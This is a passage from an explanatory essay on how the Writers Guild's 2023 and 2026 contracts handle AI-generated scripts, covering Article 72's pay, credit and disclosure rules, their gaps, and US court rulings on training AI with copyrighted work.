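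The issue became more pressing when writers learned that many of the biggest AI models had been trained on film and television dialogue. *They Ate Our Scripts* (August and Mazin, 2025) discusses this training, which August had already called "theft, not fair use". Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In December 2024 the Guild asked the studios to "come off the sidelines" and take AI companies to court. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters.

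US trial judges reached different conclusions in 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. In February, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* rejected a fair use defence from a company that had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool, though that tool didn't generate text. In June, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training on books without permission would be illegal in many cases.

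Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Thomas had made a similar argument in 2023, that James Joyce also learned by reading other people's books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write cannot flood the market with competing books. A poster in the *Writers Strike* thread had made nearly the same point two years earlier, writing that the law tolerates imitation partly because it used to take so much work.

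A clear win for copyright owners would do little to help the writer in Cargill's scenario, because the studio could license its scripts to an AI company, keep the money, and still hand the writer an AI draft to fix.

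## What the 2023 contract changed and what has happened since

The 2023 contract blocked the pay cut that Cargill described. A studio may still give a writer an AI-generated script, but it must disclose that AI produced it and pay the writer at least the minimum for writing a new script. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. On training, the agreement that replaced it in May 2026 added only a requirement to tell the Guild about certain deals.

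### From annual meetings to a deal

The AMPTP first improved on its offer of annual meetings on 11 August, after 102 days of the strike, and published the details on 22 August (AMPTP, 2023). Under the new offer, a writer who reworked an AI-generated screenplay would get the fee for a screenplay with no assigned material, not the fee for a rewrite. AI text would not affect credit or separated rights, companies would disclose it, and no company could require a writer to use AI.

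By August this promise was only weak evidence that the studios had never planned to cut fees, because the strike had already stopped script work for three months. It also gave up a saving that no studio was known to have made.

The AMPTP also pointed out, as proof of its generosity, that its offer gave writers more protection against AI text than they had against a script bought from a British writer working outside the MBA. The comparison suggests that a studio could already reduce what it owed a writer by handing them an outside script, which is close to what August had warned about.

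The WGA replied in its *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) that the whole package was "neither nothing, nor nearly enough". It acknowledged movement on AI but said the companies still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI to write new material. In a later statement, the AMPTP said the two sides had exchanged further AI proposals on 16 and 17 August and were close. It also said the WGA had not answered when asked to identify any remaining gaps, although the WGA's letter to members had named AI training as one.

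By late August, the studios had conceded on the rewrite fee but not on training. They may have cared more about keeping their options open on training than about cheap rewrites. They may also have been reluctant to make promises about training while the law on it was unsettled.

### The AI rules

The WGA (2023) published the final terms as Article 72 of the new MBA. Under the article, AI is not a person and therefore not a writer, so its output is not literary material "under this or any prior MBA". By covering prior agreements, the article also settles whether an AI text could count as a screenplay under the old contract, which had left that question open.

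Four rules apply when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells them to base a script on it:

- The company must disclose that AI produced the text.
- The text does not count as assigned material when the company works out the writer's pay.
- It does not count as source material when the Guild and the company work out credit.
- It cannot cost the writer separated rights.

Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. A company cannot make a writer use ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require software that doesn't generate text, such as a plagiarism checker. It can also refuse to let a writer use AI, for instance because the result might be hard to copyright.

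The Guild first demanded that AI not write or rewrite literary material. Fortune (2023) reported that the deal included such a ban, but this is true only by definition, because nothing AI writes counts as literary material. Article 72 does not forbid studios from generating scripts with AI. The lack of a ban largely answers the complaint that the Guild's demand would have stopped writers from using a helpful tool, but it also leaves studios free to experiment.

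### Cargill's producer under the new rules

The first worked example in Article 72 nearly matches the one Cargill gave Mashable, in which a producer looks for a writer to fix an AI-generated text. If the AI text is roughly in the form of a screenplay and the company supplies nothing else, the rules work like this:

1. The company tells the writer that AI produced the text.
2. It can call the job a rewrite, but it owes at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra payment for working without assigned material. At pre-strike rates that came to $111,694, against $40,622 for a rewrite.
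3. The writer competes with no earlier source for credit and can still qualify for separated rights.
4. If the company later hires a second writer to revise the script, it owes that person only a rewrite fee. The first writer's script counts when the Guild decides who gets credit.

The producer might owe still more. The 2023 contract also guaranteed the writer of a first draft a paid rewrite if their fee was no more than 200% of the minimum. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says someone who fixes an AI screenplay is "the first writer of the screenplay", which implies that this guarantee covers them. If so, the producer who had hoped to pay $40,622 would owe $152,316 at the old rates.

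For television, Article 72 gives the example of a writer who turns an AI-generated story into a script and gets the fee for both the story and the script. A staffing rule elsewhere in the contract partly addresses Billy Ray's fear of being left to repair AI scripts alone. On many streaming series shot in the US or Canada, the company has to employ two writers from the room during production, in addition to the showrunner, for 20 weeks or until production ends. The company could still let them go between the planning and the shoot.

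### What the rules leave open

Article 72 guarantees only minimum pay. A writer who usually gets $250,000 for a first draft has no contractual right to that fee, so a studio could offer $150,000 and argue that the AI draft left less work to do. The writer could refuse, as before. Whether writers keep their usual fees, which was Tyler Hisel's worry, therefore still depends on bargaining power.

The protection also applies only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. Companies promised not to evade the rule by publishing AI material themselves. But if someone else sold an AI-generated novel online and a studio bought the film rights, the studio could probably treat the book as source material. It would then avoid the extra payment a writer gets for working without assigned material, but this would save it much less than Cargill feared.

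A bigger gap concerns drafts that writers make with AI. When a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the contract treats the result as literary material, not as something AI "produced". Suppose a studio pays a writer the screenplay minimum, the writer generates most of the script with ChatGPT, and the draft is poor. The studio can then pay a second writer a rewrite fee to fix it. Although the studio has saved nothing on the first draft, the second writer is in much the same position as the one in Cargill's posts.

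It is also unclear whether the studio would have to warn the second writer. According to the Guild's page, companies must disclose material that incorporates AI-generated text. But Article 72 requires disclosure only of text that AI produced, and this draft would not meet the article's definition of that.

The article also does not directly address a studio that runs a human writer's script through software and asks another writer to polish the result, and neither of the contract's worked examples covers this case. The studio could say that the original script was ordinary assigned material and pay only for a polish, thereby skipping a paid draft. The Guild could answer that the version the studio handed over was AI-produced and that the higher fee applied.

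### What Cargill had asked for

The contract gave Cargill most of what he had asked for in his Twitter posts, which were about pay. He had asked for more in his interview with Mashable, where he said he shared the Guild's position that no writer should "ever be handed" AI-generated content to rewrite or polish. The contract allows a studio to give writers such content if it discloses the source and pays the higher fee.

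The compromise makes sense if the complaint is about money. A studio has much less reason to generate a bad script when it must pay for a new one anyway. But the compromise doesn't help writers who object to the work itself. If they need the job, they may still have to spend months repairing a script they think should never have existed.

Cargill also wanted to stop studios from using writers' scripts to generate new ones. Article 72 instead says that the law is uncertain and that each side reserves its rights. For example, television writers who have kept certain rights in their work, or the Guild on their behalf, may argue that those rights cover using the work to train AI. The article leaves that question unresolved, and it gives film writers whose studios own the copyright much less protection than a ban would.

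### Verdicts on the deal

The Guild calls the 2023 protections "groundbreaking". John Rogers, a member of its West board, said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry* that AI-generated work "does not stand on its own", so a studio cannot treat it like a book to adapt. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Fortune he hoped the deal would be a model for other industries that produce content. In April 2024 Brookings called the deal a "remarkable victory" for writers.

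*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), published by the labour-relations site LRI Online, argued that Article 72 protected studios as much as writers and did not necessarily result from anything the union had achieved in negotiations.

The first criticism is fair. Studios kept the right to generate scripts, to veto a writer's use of AI and to argue that they may train AI on scripts they own. The second is harder to accept. The AMPTP had said in early May that AI could not be a writer, so it conceded little by agreeing to that part of the article. But it offered to pay the full screenplay fee for work on an AI draft only after more than three months of the strike. Other concerns, such as copyright, may have changed its position, but the timing favours the Guild's explanation.

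### Have studios tried it?

The contract requires each company to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses AI and plans to use it. In 2025 Written By, the Guild's magazine, reported that the Guild had met every major studio individually and had seen no evidence that they were generating written material with AI or assigning writers to work with it.

This counts against the idea that studios rushed to do what Cargill predicted. The Guild had good reason to publicise any violation it found, and it asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. But its knowledge depends on what companies disclose and what writers notice. An executive who generates an outline, edits it and sends it on as their own idea may leave no trace. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, says employers must disclose even AI-generated notes, but a writer has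 no easy way to tell who or what wrote them.

The finding also covers only the major studios, not companies that have not signed the MBA, where writers have no contractual right to disclosure or to the Guild's minimums. Underpaid repair work is more likely on low-budget, formulaic productions outside the contract than on a large studio film.

Even if the finding is accurate, it can't show what studios would have done without Article 72, because the contract removed most of the scheme's savings within five months of Cargill's posts. Studios may have avoided the scheme because of the rule, because the drafts were too poor, or because they never had much interest in it.

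The Guild also tells writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, including on Zoom, because a transcript amounts to leaving written material behind for free. A full transcript of a pitch is much more useful to a studio than a bare premise.

Reports of how people in Hollywood use and view AI are more mixed. Josh Rottenberg interviewed screenwriters and filmmakers for a report excerpted in Longreads' *Hollywood's Being Reshaped by Generative AI. What Does That Mean for Screenwriters?* (2025). Some thought AI was a gimmick, and others thought it was a revolution. Rottenberg suggested that some executives might already be imagining a future with fewer writers, partly because studios spend so much on scripts that may never work. That gives executives a motive to replace writers but doesn't show that they have replaced any. Paul Schrader's request for film ideas, reported in 2026, was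 a writer's experiment, not a studio assignment.

### Fewer jobs for writers

Screenwriters have had less work since the strike. The WGA (2026) said in its summary of the 2026 contract that an "industry contraction" had reduced the number of jobs. More writers were relying on credits from earlier work to keep their health insurance, which strained the Guild's health fund because companies pay nothing into it when a writer uses those credits.

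A fall in the number of writing jobs could result from AI replacing writers or from studios making fewer films and series. The Guild blamed the contraction and did not mention AI in that passage, although it had been campaigning against AI companies for years. Comparisons with 2023 are also difficult because writers were on strike for 148 days that year.

Separating the two causes would require knowing whether studios were hiring fewer writers for each project or paying less for similar jobs. A fall in the total number of working writers can't establish either. It is also weak evidence for or against Cargill's original claim, which was about the fee paid to a writer who still had a job.

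### The 2026 agreement

The 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026. This time the two sides reached a tentative deal without a strike, after roughly three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. The new MBA runs for four years, from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, and keeps all the AI protections from 2023.

Its one change to Article 72 requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it grants a paid licence that lets an outside company train AI on scripts covered by the MBA (WGA, 2026). The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The clause does not give writers a share of the money or let them refuse. Because the company does not have to give notice before it grants a licence, the Guild has little chance to stop a deal in advance.

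Outside its AI article, the new contract also creates a "page-one rewrite", in which the company tells the writer to replace all or substantially all of an existing screenplay. This is relevant to Cargill's view that fixing a bad script can be as much work as writing one. The minimum pay for a page-one rewrite of a high-budget film is $57,500 in the first year, about 42% more than the rewrite minimum before the 2023 strike, although general pay rises account for part of the difference.

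The new fee mostly matters for scripts by human writers, since a writer who reworks a studio's AI draft should already get the higher screenplay fee. It could also help the second writer in the case above, who inherits a poor draft that someone else made with ChatGPT. But it applies only if the writer's contract uses the words "page-one rewrite". A studio can call the job an ordinary rewrite, and a writer with little bargaining power may have to accept that.

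The notice rule on training is also narrow. It covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems that are commercially available to the public, so a studio that trained a private system on its own scripts would not have to give notice. The Guild could ask about the system at its regular meetings, but the contract would not clearly stop the studio from using it to generate new scripts, which Cargill had wanted to prevent. The Guild has continued to fight over training elsewhere, and in October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting the New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.
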